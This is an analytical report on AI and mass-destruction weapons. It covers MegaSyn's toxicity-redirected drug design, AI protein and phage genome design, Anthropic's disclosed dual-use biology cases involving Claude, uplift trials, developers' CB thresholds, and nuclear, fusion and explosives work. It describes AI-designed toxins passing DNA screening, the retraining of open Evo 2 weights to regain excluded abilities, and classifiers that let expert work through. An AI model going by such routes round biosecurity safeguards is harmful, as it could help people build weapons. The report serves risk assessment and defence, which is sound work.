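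The known agents on the list are some evidence that the search was heading towards real poisons. But VX's structure has been public for decades, so finding it again gave nobody a new capability. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, describe the study as a wake-up call but point out that chemists already know how to make the traditional agents, which makes them an easier choice than new ones. Invernizzi co-wrote both papers, so this qualification comes partly from the original team.

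Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied past bioweapons programmes, objected more broadly, telling Scientific American that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice and that regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied in the same article that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. It could do so only for someone held up by a lack of candidates. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists were not, because they picked a known nerve agent.

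MegaSyn's medical work also shows that most of the job remains after it produces a list of molecules. In *Enhanced Antiviral Activity of Novel Umifenovir Derivatives against SARS-CoV-2*, researchers used it to generate 200 possible drugs against the COVID-19 virus, then selected two to make and test.

According to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, the study showed how easily someone can redirect a drug-design system towards toxicity, and that hazard remains even if all 40,000 predictions were wrong. This is the study's firmest result, though it is narrower than the headlines suggested.

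The dual-use risk is also hard to remove. *HybridMolGen*, which describes a later molecule generator, acknowledges the risk and makes toxicity filters compulsory. These filters stop an ordinary user from designing a poison by accident, but each one is itself a toxicity predictor, so it carries the same risk. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* discusses withholding sensitive data instead. That would hinder a poisoner but would also leave honest chemists with worse warnings about the most dangerous compounds.

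### Proteins on request

Biological design tools generate designs for proteins, roughly as MegaSyn does for small molecules. Many medicines are proteins, and so are some of the strongest poisons, including botulinum toxin, which doctors use in tiny doses to treat migraine and muscle spasms.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the progress of these tools in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Early models such as AlphaFold predicted the shape of a protein from its sequence, the chain of chemical units that makes it up. Later models write new sequences. ESM3 produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. AlphaProteo designed proteins that bind to a chosen target, and across seven targets they bound 3 to 300 times more strongly than earlier designs. Laboratory tests confirmed both results, so the evidence for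 them is much stronger than the evidence for the 40,000 molecules.

The same design task can produce a protein that attaches to a virus and may serve as a treatment, or one that attaches to a human protein and may be a painkiller or a poison, depending on the target and the dose. Another tool in the review made more stable versions of a protein from the H5N1 bird flu virus. Stability is useful in a vaccine, but the work also shows that a model can improve part of a dangerous virus on request.

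Access to AI-enabled biological tools has little to do with how dangerous they are. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 such tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the best in detail. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The distinction between specialised and general tools is also becoming less clear, since Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new binding proteins on its own that worked in laboratory tests.

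Suppliers of made-to-order DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, which gives some protection against harmful designs. But according to Scientific American, Microsoft found in 2025 that AI-generated versions of toxic proteins had passed those checks, and developers quickly released patches.

### Sixteen working viruses

Designing a whole virus is harder than designing a protein because the virus's genes have to work together. *AI and biosecurity (2024)*, an article from Johns Hopkins and other universities, said that models at the time still gave only a "blurry image" of new bacterial genomes.

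In August 2026, *Science* published King, Driscoll and colleagues' *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, the first report of complete virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The team, at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. According to The New York Times (2026), the models were trained on about nine trillion nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code.

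The researchers used ΦX174, a phage with 11 genes and only 5,386 nucleotides, as their template. They trained the models further on its relatives, generated thousands of sequences, and filtered out those that lacked the right genes or might infect the wrong host. They built 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working phages.

Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that each of these phages had 67 to 392 mutations that its nearest natural relative lacks, and that the most unusual would count as a new species by some definitions. One used a distant relative's protein, which human engineers had tried and failed to fit into ΦX174.

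Some of the new phages killed bacteria faster than ΦX174 did. A mixture of them also overcame three strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, which matters because doctors hope to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The phages that overcame the resistance had evolved in the dish, combining DNA from two or three of the AI designs as they multiplied.

A success rate of one in 18 was good enough because testing a phage is quick and safe. The researchers added each design to harmless bacteria and saw within two or three hours whether the bacteria were dying. No comparable test exists for how a new virus would spread among people.

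Chan and colleagues divide the remaining progress into separate steps, from predicting a protein's shape, to designing a gene and then a genome, to building a living organism and finally a dangerous one. The phage work produced a viable virus, but nobody has published an AI-designed human pathogen that works. Evo 2 also handles the large-scale organisation of longer genomes poorly, and the genome of a bacterium such as *E. coli* is more than 800 times as long as ΦX174's, so the 2024 description of blurry bacterial genomes may still be roughly accurate.

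Known viruses can be dangerous too, and rebuilding one doesn't require AI. In 2020 vaccine makers started work from the published genome of the COVID-19 virus, and a Swiss laboratory used the same genome to reconstruct the virus within 33 days of the genome's publication. Brackmann and colleagues note that the risk of misuse arises only if building a virus is easier than finding a natural sample, or if someone wants to alter it. AI design matters mainly for altering viruses.

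### What the developers left out

The Evo team kept viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Arc Institute concludes that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences", but that claim is too strong for a model that anyone can download and retrain. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on some of the excluded viruses. The model gained a modest ability to recognise worrying variants of one human virus. This falls far short of designing a virus, but it shows that leaving data out is a weak safeguard once the weights are public.

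Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Scientific American that it isn't clear how training data translate into what a model can do. If so, nobody can be sure how much data a developer has to remove. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports a proposal to restrict only a narrow band of data, such as records that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, and to leave most biological data open. Restricting access would work better than filtering at one company, because someone retraining an open model would also struggle to get the data, but it can't keep people from using records that are already public.

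Researchers disagree about how alarming the phage study is. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, whose commentary accompanied it in Science, called for laws that require the screening of DNA orders, as Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* says the study does not show that AI can design a pandemic virus, but raises the concern that the open release of Evo 2 makes its use hard to control. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done in the open* argues for openness, though it accepts that synthetic viruses raise serious safety concerns. The phage paper gives reasonable support to the case for publication, since outsiders can see exactly how many designs failed.

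### Five researchers and Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report also includes five cases in biology. All five involve working scientists, and the company says it does not claim they intended harm. It withholds their countries and institutions.

| Research | Medical use | Harmful use | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread better and escape immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Classifier blocked the grant application; Claude later edited research documents |
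| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Spotting a dangerous natural strain early | Creating such a strain, or releasing one by accident | Weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and writing |
| How viruses in the smallpox family disable immunity | Weakening a virus | Preserving or strengthening the same ability | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A catalogue of venom molecules, with software to improve them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Helped build both |
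| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | Mostly therapies | New toxic agents | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports |

The smallpox-family case is much like the toxicity predictor. To weaken a virus by removing a gene, a scientist first has to learn which gene protects it from the immune system. Someone else could use the same finding to decide which gene to keep. Likewise, the bird flu researcher could not describe the mutations to watch for in wild birds without also describing those that would make the virus worse.

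The venom case is closer to MegaSyn. The researcher wanted new painkillers, and Anthropic accepts that the project had an explicit therapeutic goal. But the catalogue covered molecules that paralyse as well as ones that relieve pain, and some were related to toxins already under government export controls. A user could have the software design either kind.

Claude's contribution varied widely. Anthropic's classifiers had limited the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, and the company describes those models' help as mainly clerical. The classifiers let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. They are meant to stop novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds that can't spread from person to person.

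None of the five cases shows that anyone was building a weapon, and Anthropic does not present them as signs of an imminent threat. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Without the names, outsiders can't check how it judged the five cases.

### Why stated purpose is a poor guide

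Each of these projects had a respectable medical or scientific purpose on paper, but so would a competently run weapons project. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 virology projects secretly serves a weapons programme, and that all 1,000 have a stated medical purpose. Reading a project's stated purpose then leaves the chance that it serves a weapons programme unchanged at 0.1%.

Other clues help, but less than they seem to. Suppose half of secret weapons projects take place at military institutes, compared with 5% of innocent ones. A project at a military institute then has about a 1% chance of serving a weapons programme, up from 0.1%, so about 99 in 100 projects picked out this way are innocent. Armies have good reasons to study infectious disease, since it has often killed more soldiers than the enemy did.

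Anthropic relies partly on clues of this kind. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, and the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports. The vagueness could have been meant to hide weapons work or to protect unpublished results from rivals. The users also disguised their locations, but this is weak evidence of weapons work because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their countries, and a cancer researcher there would have to do the same to use it.

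People who openly state harmful intent are mostly amateurs, and even a sincere statement of good intent can mislead. For example, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat, which developed and produced biological weapons, employed thousands of scientists. According to Anthropic, most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research because nobody had told them the programme's overall goal. The company cites Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, who defected to the United States in 1992 and described colleagues who learned the truth only when they were promoted into an inner circle.

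Alibek is only one witness, and a defector has reasons to make his story striking. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed, but this doesn't confirm how many of its staff were unaware of it. If Alibek is right, an investigator could have interviewed most of Biopreparat's scientists, received honest answers, and still missed the weapons programme. Someone who reads a single conversation with Claude has the same problem, because the conversation may contain one harmless-looking piece of a project whose purpose even the user doesn't know.

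This precedent is easy to abuse. Because innocent work is compatible with a secret weapons programme, a suspicious government can accuse any laboratory it dislikes, and no scientist can disprove the charge by explaining what the research is for. Evidence that distinguishes the two uses tends to come later, from the amounts of an agent a laboratory produces and the equipment it has for spreading it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 reflects this by banning agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it has no inspection system to check whether states comply.

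Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably detect intent in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through vetted access. Checking a user's identity and employer would keep out impostors and many amateurs. But it would probably have let in most of the staff of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons agency, because they were microbiologists employed at real institutes.

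## How much AI helps people make biological weapons

The main public fear about AI and biological weapons is that a model could teach people to grow dangerous microbes, which Biopreparat's scientists already knew how to do. Researchers have tried to measure this kind of help, called uplift, but they can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so each study uses a safer substitute, such as an exam, a written plan or harmless laboratory work. Much of the disagreement about the results is about how well the substitute represents making a weapon.

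### Four ways to measure uplift

Question-and-answer tests are the cheapest way to evaluate models. A developer can ask every new model the same few hundred questions and compare the scores with those of human specialists. The scores measure how well a model answers questions, but not how much it would help someone working in a laboratory.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, usually with its safeguards switched off, and judge whether the answers are accurate and would help someone build a weapon. They can find dangerous answers to questions that no fixed test includes. But without a comparison group, they can't tell how much a determined user would have found without the model. OpenAI and Anthropic relied on judgements of this kind in 2024, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier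 Language Models*.

A planning exercise compares people who use an AI model with people who have only the internet. Both groups write plans for a biological attack, and experts score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Nobody carries out the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would happen if someone did.

Laboratory trials produce an observable result, because the cells either grow or die. But they take months to prepare, and the organisers normally supply equipment and materials that a real group would have to find for itself. AI companies have rarely reported trials of any kind with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists only one such trial, by Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon.

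### RAND's plans and a virology exam

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) ran an early planning study for RAND, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They had 15 small groups plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Each group had up to seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours. Experts scored how workable the plans were, and the scores did not differ significantly between groups with and without a model. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 64% of the time (p = 0.64).

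This result was mildly reassuring about the models of summer 2023. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that their method was sensitive to who was in each group, and with only 15 groups, one able biologist could shift the average. Walsh (2024) warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against treating this study and another early one as conclusive.

By 2025 the best models were beating specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published that year, has 279 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, including what to do when an experiment goes wrong. It leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A model gets a question right only if it picks every true statement from a list and no false ones, so random guessing on a list of five would succeed one time in 32. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang,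 Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities.

Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of this ability novices could use. They gave the virology test and seven other sets of computer-based tasks to 57 biology novices. With only the internet, novices scored 5.1% on the virology test. With several leading models they scored 27.7%, and experts without models scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, the models raised the novices' score from 10.4% to 41.3%, and the experts scored 31%.

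Zhang and colleagues report that, across all the tasks, novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer with and without models. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, making it between three and four times as high. The gain is large, but only ten people took the written tests, working with models on some tasks and without them on others.

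The models gave no advantage on one task, virus design, where novices without them scored 58% and novices with them scored 53%. The organisers had given everyone the key published paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the right literature but not search for it. If so, part of the uplift on the other tasks may have come from finding information faster. They also accidentally left out a required section of the participants' instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

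In one study, AI models alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. A novice who can't judge an answer may reject a correct one, and the novices in the study who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot of hands-on work at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, its users would still lead by at least this much by chance about one time in four.

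After a second attempt, four of the five people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the other group's total as three, although its account of the individual attempts adds up to two. Staff helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. While designing the study, the team had tried a version of ChatGPT that handled video and speech, but its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the volunteers' equipment didn't have.

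Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no protocol or teacher. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

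The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that carries the gene for a glowing protein. Four people with access to AI models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%).

The main comparison therefore rests on nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

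People with models had better intermediate results. In the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of people without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at all but the last step of assembling DNA. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for DNA assembly.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial, which also included measuring small volumes of liquid and quantities of RNA. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it by about a quarter. The estimated probability that they helped at all is about 86%.

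In the same analysis, the gain for the whole core sequence was 1.32-fold, probably because a participant had to finish all three tasks and the models did not help people finish the DNA task. Multiplying together a gain of 1.42 for each of the three tasks would wrongly suggest a nearly threefold gain.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

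Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, also studied planning, with a far larger sample. They had 527 non-experts write attack plans in four fields, including about 140 people in biology. They counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch with a model and when they used one to improve an existing plan.

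By that standard, the unreleased model they tested gave no material uplift in biology or chemistry. It met the standard only on plans for radiological weapons, and further training and filters brought it below that level before release. A model could give a would-be attacker some help without meeting the standard, so the biology result doesn't show that the model was useless.

### Why the 2025 results don't settle the question for 2026

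The participants in Hong's trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the trial ended. The models' errors in DNA sequences were one of the participants' main obstacles, and newer models may well have removed that obstacle. Chan and colleagues report that AI agents have since outperformed the median expert at designing DNA fragments on a computer. Better models would probably be less help to someone who can't keep a cell culture free of contamination.

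People may also be getting better at using models. In the trial, 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded a photograph, although one could have shown what was going wrong. But the participants who used the models most did no better at the cell task, so more practice at prompting might not have made much difference.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was easier than a real weapons project in some ways, because the participants had free equipment and materials and did not have to work in secret. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models, so the size of any improvement since then is unknown.

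High test scores don't show that a model can help a beginner in the lab. An expert who writes an exam question has already worked out which details matter and put them in technical language, while a beginner whose cells are dying may not know what to report. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an AI developer's account of its own model, therefore treats the virology test as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. In Hong's trial, models of the generation that beat most virologists on the exam did not measurably help novices finish the core sequence.

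A low score on such tests is fairly good evidence of low risk, because a model that can't answer basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. The leading models now pass, so their developers need other evidence to conclude that the risk is low.

### What the developers' thresholds mean

Under its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices with a basic technical background enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help novices this much but could not rule it out.

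Anthropic uses two thresholds, which the notes *CB Threat Models* summarise. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a known chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel one.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.1, placed the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Anthropic also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, according to its *Transparency Hub*.

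Crossing one of these thresholds triggers stronger safeguards, but it doesn't mean that anyone has observed novices succeeding. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift under an earlier version of the thresholds, and released it with extra safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025). The same model was available to participants in Hong's trial, where models made no significant difference to how many people finished. These findings are compatible because a company deciding on safeguards considers whether serious help is possible, while the trial estimated the average effect on its participants.

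CB-2 has been harder to define. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the definition previously covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but this sounds like a higher bar than helping a moderately resourced team.

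Anthropic adopted the new wording shortly before it released Mythos 5 in June 2026. The *Claude Fable 5* card places that model below CB-2 but calls the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the older wording, that statement would have been harder to reconcile with placing the model below the threshold.

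MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic's CB-2 decision depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations by people. This is hard to avoid, because no exam can show whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist for an entire project, and few such specialists exist to compare it with.

### Novices, trained teams and states

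Nearly all the evidence concerns novices, because they are the easiest people to recruit for a trial. Trained people may gain more from AI. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology can ask a model more precise questions and judge its answers better than a beginner. A team that can already grow cells reliably is also more likely to get stuck on a question that a model can answer.

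The best public evidence on trained users comes from developers' own assessments and from cases such as the five researchers whose work Anthropic disclosed. *CB Threat Models* reports that Mythos Preview gave even experts information that saved them substantial time. Saving an expert time is different from making a failing project succeed, and no public randomised trial has measured either effect for a team with laboratory training.

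There is even less evidence about how much AI would help states. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), quotes part of an older Anthropic threshold, which a model would reach by raising a second-tier state bioweapons programme to the level of a first-tier one. No experiment could test that directly. A state can already hire virologists and build laboratories, so a model would mostly save it time or let it keep a secret programme smaller. Ouagrham-Gormley's history of bioweapons programmes suggests that bad management would still waste much of the benefit.

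A large multiplier for novices doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in risk, because their starting chances are so low. The following numbers are invented for illustration:

| Group | Number who try | Chance of success without AI | With AI | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | rise from 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Trained teams | 10 | 5% | 7% | rise from 0.5 to 0.7 |

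AI quadruples the novices' chances of success and raises the trained teams' chances by less than half, but the expected number of successful attacks rises by similar amounts, 0.3 for the novices and 0.2 for the trained teams. If only 100 novices try, their increase falls to 0.03, and the trained teams account for most of the total increase.

### Knowledge, practice, materials and motive

Zhang and colleagues think that specialised expertise has historically been one of the most important barriers to biological weapons, and that models may already be lowering it. Romero-Severson and colleagues respond that untrained people more often lack skill than knowledge, so they moved their study from desk work to the laboratory.

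Hong's trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices with only the internet kept human cells alive. The organisers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, so tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier there than they had thought. Far more people failed the DNA task, which depended more on choosing the right fragments and reagents. That suggests that missing knowledge still holds novices back, and that models good enough to supply it could help more than the 2025 ones did. But most participants with models also failed to produce the virus, and some of those failures probably came more from a lack of practice than a lack of information.

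Materials are less of an obstacle to making biological weapons than nuclear ones. Romero-Severson and colleagues note that biological work uses common equipment and naturally abundant organisms, whereas a nuclear bomb needs fissile material that governments can guard. A biological weapon still needs a dangerous strain, which Aum Shinrikyo most likely never had. The laboratory trials can't show how much a model would help someone obtain such a strain, because the organisers gave participants harmless materials at the start.

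People who doubt that AI will lead to attacks also point to motive, since few groups have ever seriously tried to make a biological weapon and most terrorists choose guns or bombs. In the table, the number who try matters as much as the multiplier, and past cases suggest that few try. But that number might grow, because some groups may have chosen bombs partly because biology looked too difficult.

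## Nuclear, fusion and explosives research

A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Making them takes large plants, unusual purchases and a lot of electricity, which inspectors and satellites can often detect. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made sarin, bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993, partly to look for uranium, but never came close to building a bomb. Even with a chatbot to explain the physics, the cult would still have had no enriched uranium.

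AI can therefore replace less of the work in a new nuclear programme than in a biological one. It can do more for states that already have warheads, because they have the material and much of their remaining work is design, simulation and testing. Most of the measurable results so far come from these states' laboratories.

### Enrichment for reactors and bombs

About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium (0.7%) are uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and bombs typically use around 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share by removing the other atoms. Starting with 1,000 natural atoms, a plant has to remove about 825 to reach 4%, and only about 167 more to reach 90%. This ignores losses, but it explains why a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the separation needed for bomb material.

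Reactors pose a similar problem, because uranium fuel turns partly into plutonium as it burns. A reprocessing plant can separate the plutonium for new fuel or for weapons.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that language models may guide people in designing enrichment plants, modelling reactors and reprocessing spent fuel. They add that 3D printers might produce parts that suppliers refuse to sell. They present these as possibilities, and there is very little public evidence that AI has improved a real enrichment plant. Governments keep such work secret, and a controlled trial would be hard to publish safely.

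### A forecast of fusion ignition

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California fires the world's most energetic laser at a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel. On 5 December 2022, the laser delivered about 2.1 megajoules of light and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, the first time an experiment of this kind had achieved ignition. Running the laser took far more electricity than the fusion released, so a fusion power station is still a long way off.

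Thermonuclear warheads also fuse hydrogen under extreme heat and pressure. The United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, and its scientists use measurements from NIF to check their warhead simulations. Livermore slides by Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction*, list as uses of ignition clean energy, basic science and stockpile stewardship, the upkeep of warheads without nuclear tests. In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos achieved ignition with a capsule holder that had windows. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore achieve fusion ignition with groundbreaking approach* (2025) presents the result as widening the range of stockpile experiments.

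Machine learning helped forecast the 2022 result. People designed the shot, and the models then estimated how well the design would tolerate small imperfections in the capsule and laser. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* describes how the team estimated the chance that the new design would ignite by combining large numbers of simulations with what it had learned from past shots, including repeats of an August 2021 shot that had produced 1.35 megajoules.

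Accounts differ on the size of that estimate. Imperial College London's *Predicting fusion ignition* puts the forecast made a week before the shot at about 50%, much higher than for any earlier design. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes the published model, which gave 74%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. The lower figure is safer to cite as a prediction, because the team could have refined the published model after learning the result.

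One success can't show which forecast was better, because ignition was only about 1.5 times as likely under the 74% forecast as under the 50% one. Checking the forecasts properly would take many shots, but one of the researchers told Gizmodo that the facility can make only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year. This limit also makes a decent forecast valuable, because it can help researchers avoid using shots on poor designs.

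Livermore has since added language models to the design work. *LLNL touts AI agent to help with fusion target design* (Buntz, 2025) describes a system called MADA that connects them to one of the laboratory's physics programs and automatically writes the program's input files. The team includes staff from Los Alamos and Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, and Nuclear Engineering International reports that the US nuclear weapons agency helps fund the project. MADA should save designers time, but only laser shots can show whether its designs are better.

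### Plasma control and neutron sources

Most other fusion research uses tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot gas, or plasma, in place with magnets. In 2022 Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller in a simulator, then used it to control the magnets of a real tokamak in Lausanne and hold the plasma in several shapes. In 2024 a team led by Princeton researchers used a controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego to predict one kind of instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and adjust the machine to avoid it. Both controllers were tested on working machines, so the evidence for them is stronger than for most claims about AI and energy.

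AI systems that control tokamak plasma have little to do with warheads, because the plasma is far thinner than the fuel in a bomb. The dual-use concern is that a fusion power plant's neutrons could turn uranium into plutonium, and that the plant would handle tritium, a form of hydrogen that modern warheads also use. No such plant exists yet, and better plasma control removes only one of the obstacles to building one.

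Neutron sources are already common. They range from small devices for surveying oil wells to research reactors and large accelerators, which scientists use to study materials and make medical isotopes. India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Researchers have used machine learning to predict faults in accelerators and analyse neutron measurements. There is little public evidence that AI has made a neutron source much cheaper to build or easier to hide.

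### Explosives and propellants

Explosives and propellants are energetic materials, which store a lot of energy and release it quickly. Quarries and mines break rock with explosives based on ammonium nitrate, which farmers also spread as fertiliser. Solid propellants launch satellites as well as missiles.

Chemists have trained models to predict how much energy a molecule will release and how easily it will go off by accident. Like toxicity predictors, these models are dual-use, since a mining company can use them to look for a safer explosive and a munitions maker can use them to look for a more powerful one. Even after tests confirm a prediction, someone has to produce the molecule cheaply and show that it will stay stable in storage for years.

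Those later steps have held back explosives that chemists already knew about. US Navy researchers first made one called CL-20 in 1987. It is more powerful than standard military explosives, but its high cost has kept it out of most munitions. A longer list of promising molecules wouldn't solve that problem. Public evidence of an AI-designed explosive in regular use in mining or weapons is hard to find.

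New molecules matter even less to armed groups, which already get what they need from commercial or home-made explosives. The interviews with former Boko Haram members suggest that the more immediate risk is chatbots helping people use materials they already have.

### Commercial models in the weapons laboratories

The three US weapons laboratories used machine learning long before chatbots. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory started a project called Vidya in 2019 to combine several efforts. It lists the project's aims as more efficient design and better-informed decisions about the stockpile. Since then the laboratories have adopted commercial models, partly because industry now spends far more on AI than the government does. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US warheads. Its head, Brandon Williams, said that "the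 U.S. government can no longer set the pace", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for work that would include studying how plutonium ages. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which employs nearly 10,000 people, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) opened a cloud service with Amazon for secret data on weapons.

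OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* describes work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, in which OpenAI researchers with security clearances help review uses of AI. The government's plans now go well beyond that. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which links the Energy Department's supercomputers and data with AI. According to Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, seven of the mission's first 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Some involve detecting an attack or tracing radioactive material to its source, and others involve searching old weapons-test records or speeding up the handover from warhead designers to the factories.

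In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, Williams (2026) writes that Genesis will improve warhead designs, and he wants new kinds of weapon beyond those the United States has already planned. He denies that this is an arms race and argues that the ability to field new weapons quickly will discourage rivals from seeking an advantage. Russia and China could just as easily conclude that they need the same ability. If they do, AI will have contributed to vertical proliferation, the expansion or improvement of arsenals in states that already have nuclear weapons.

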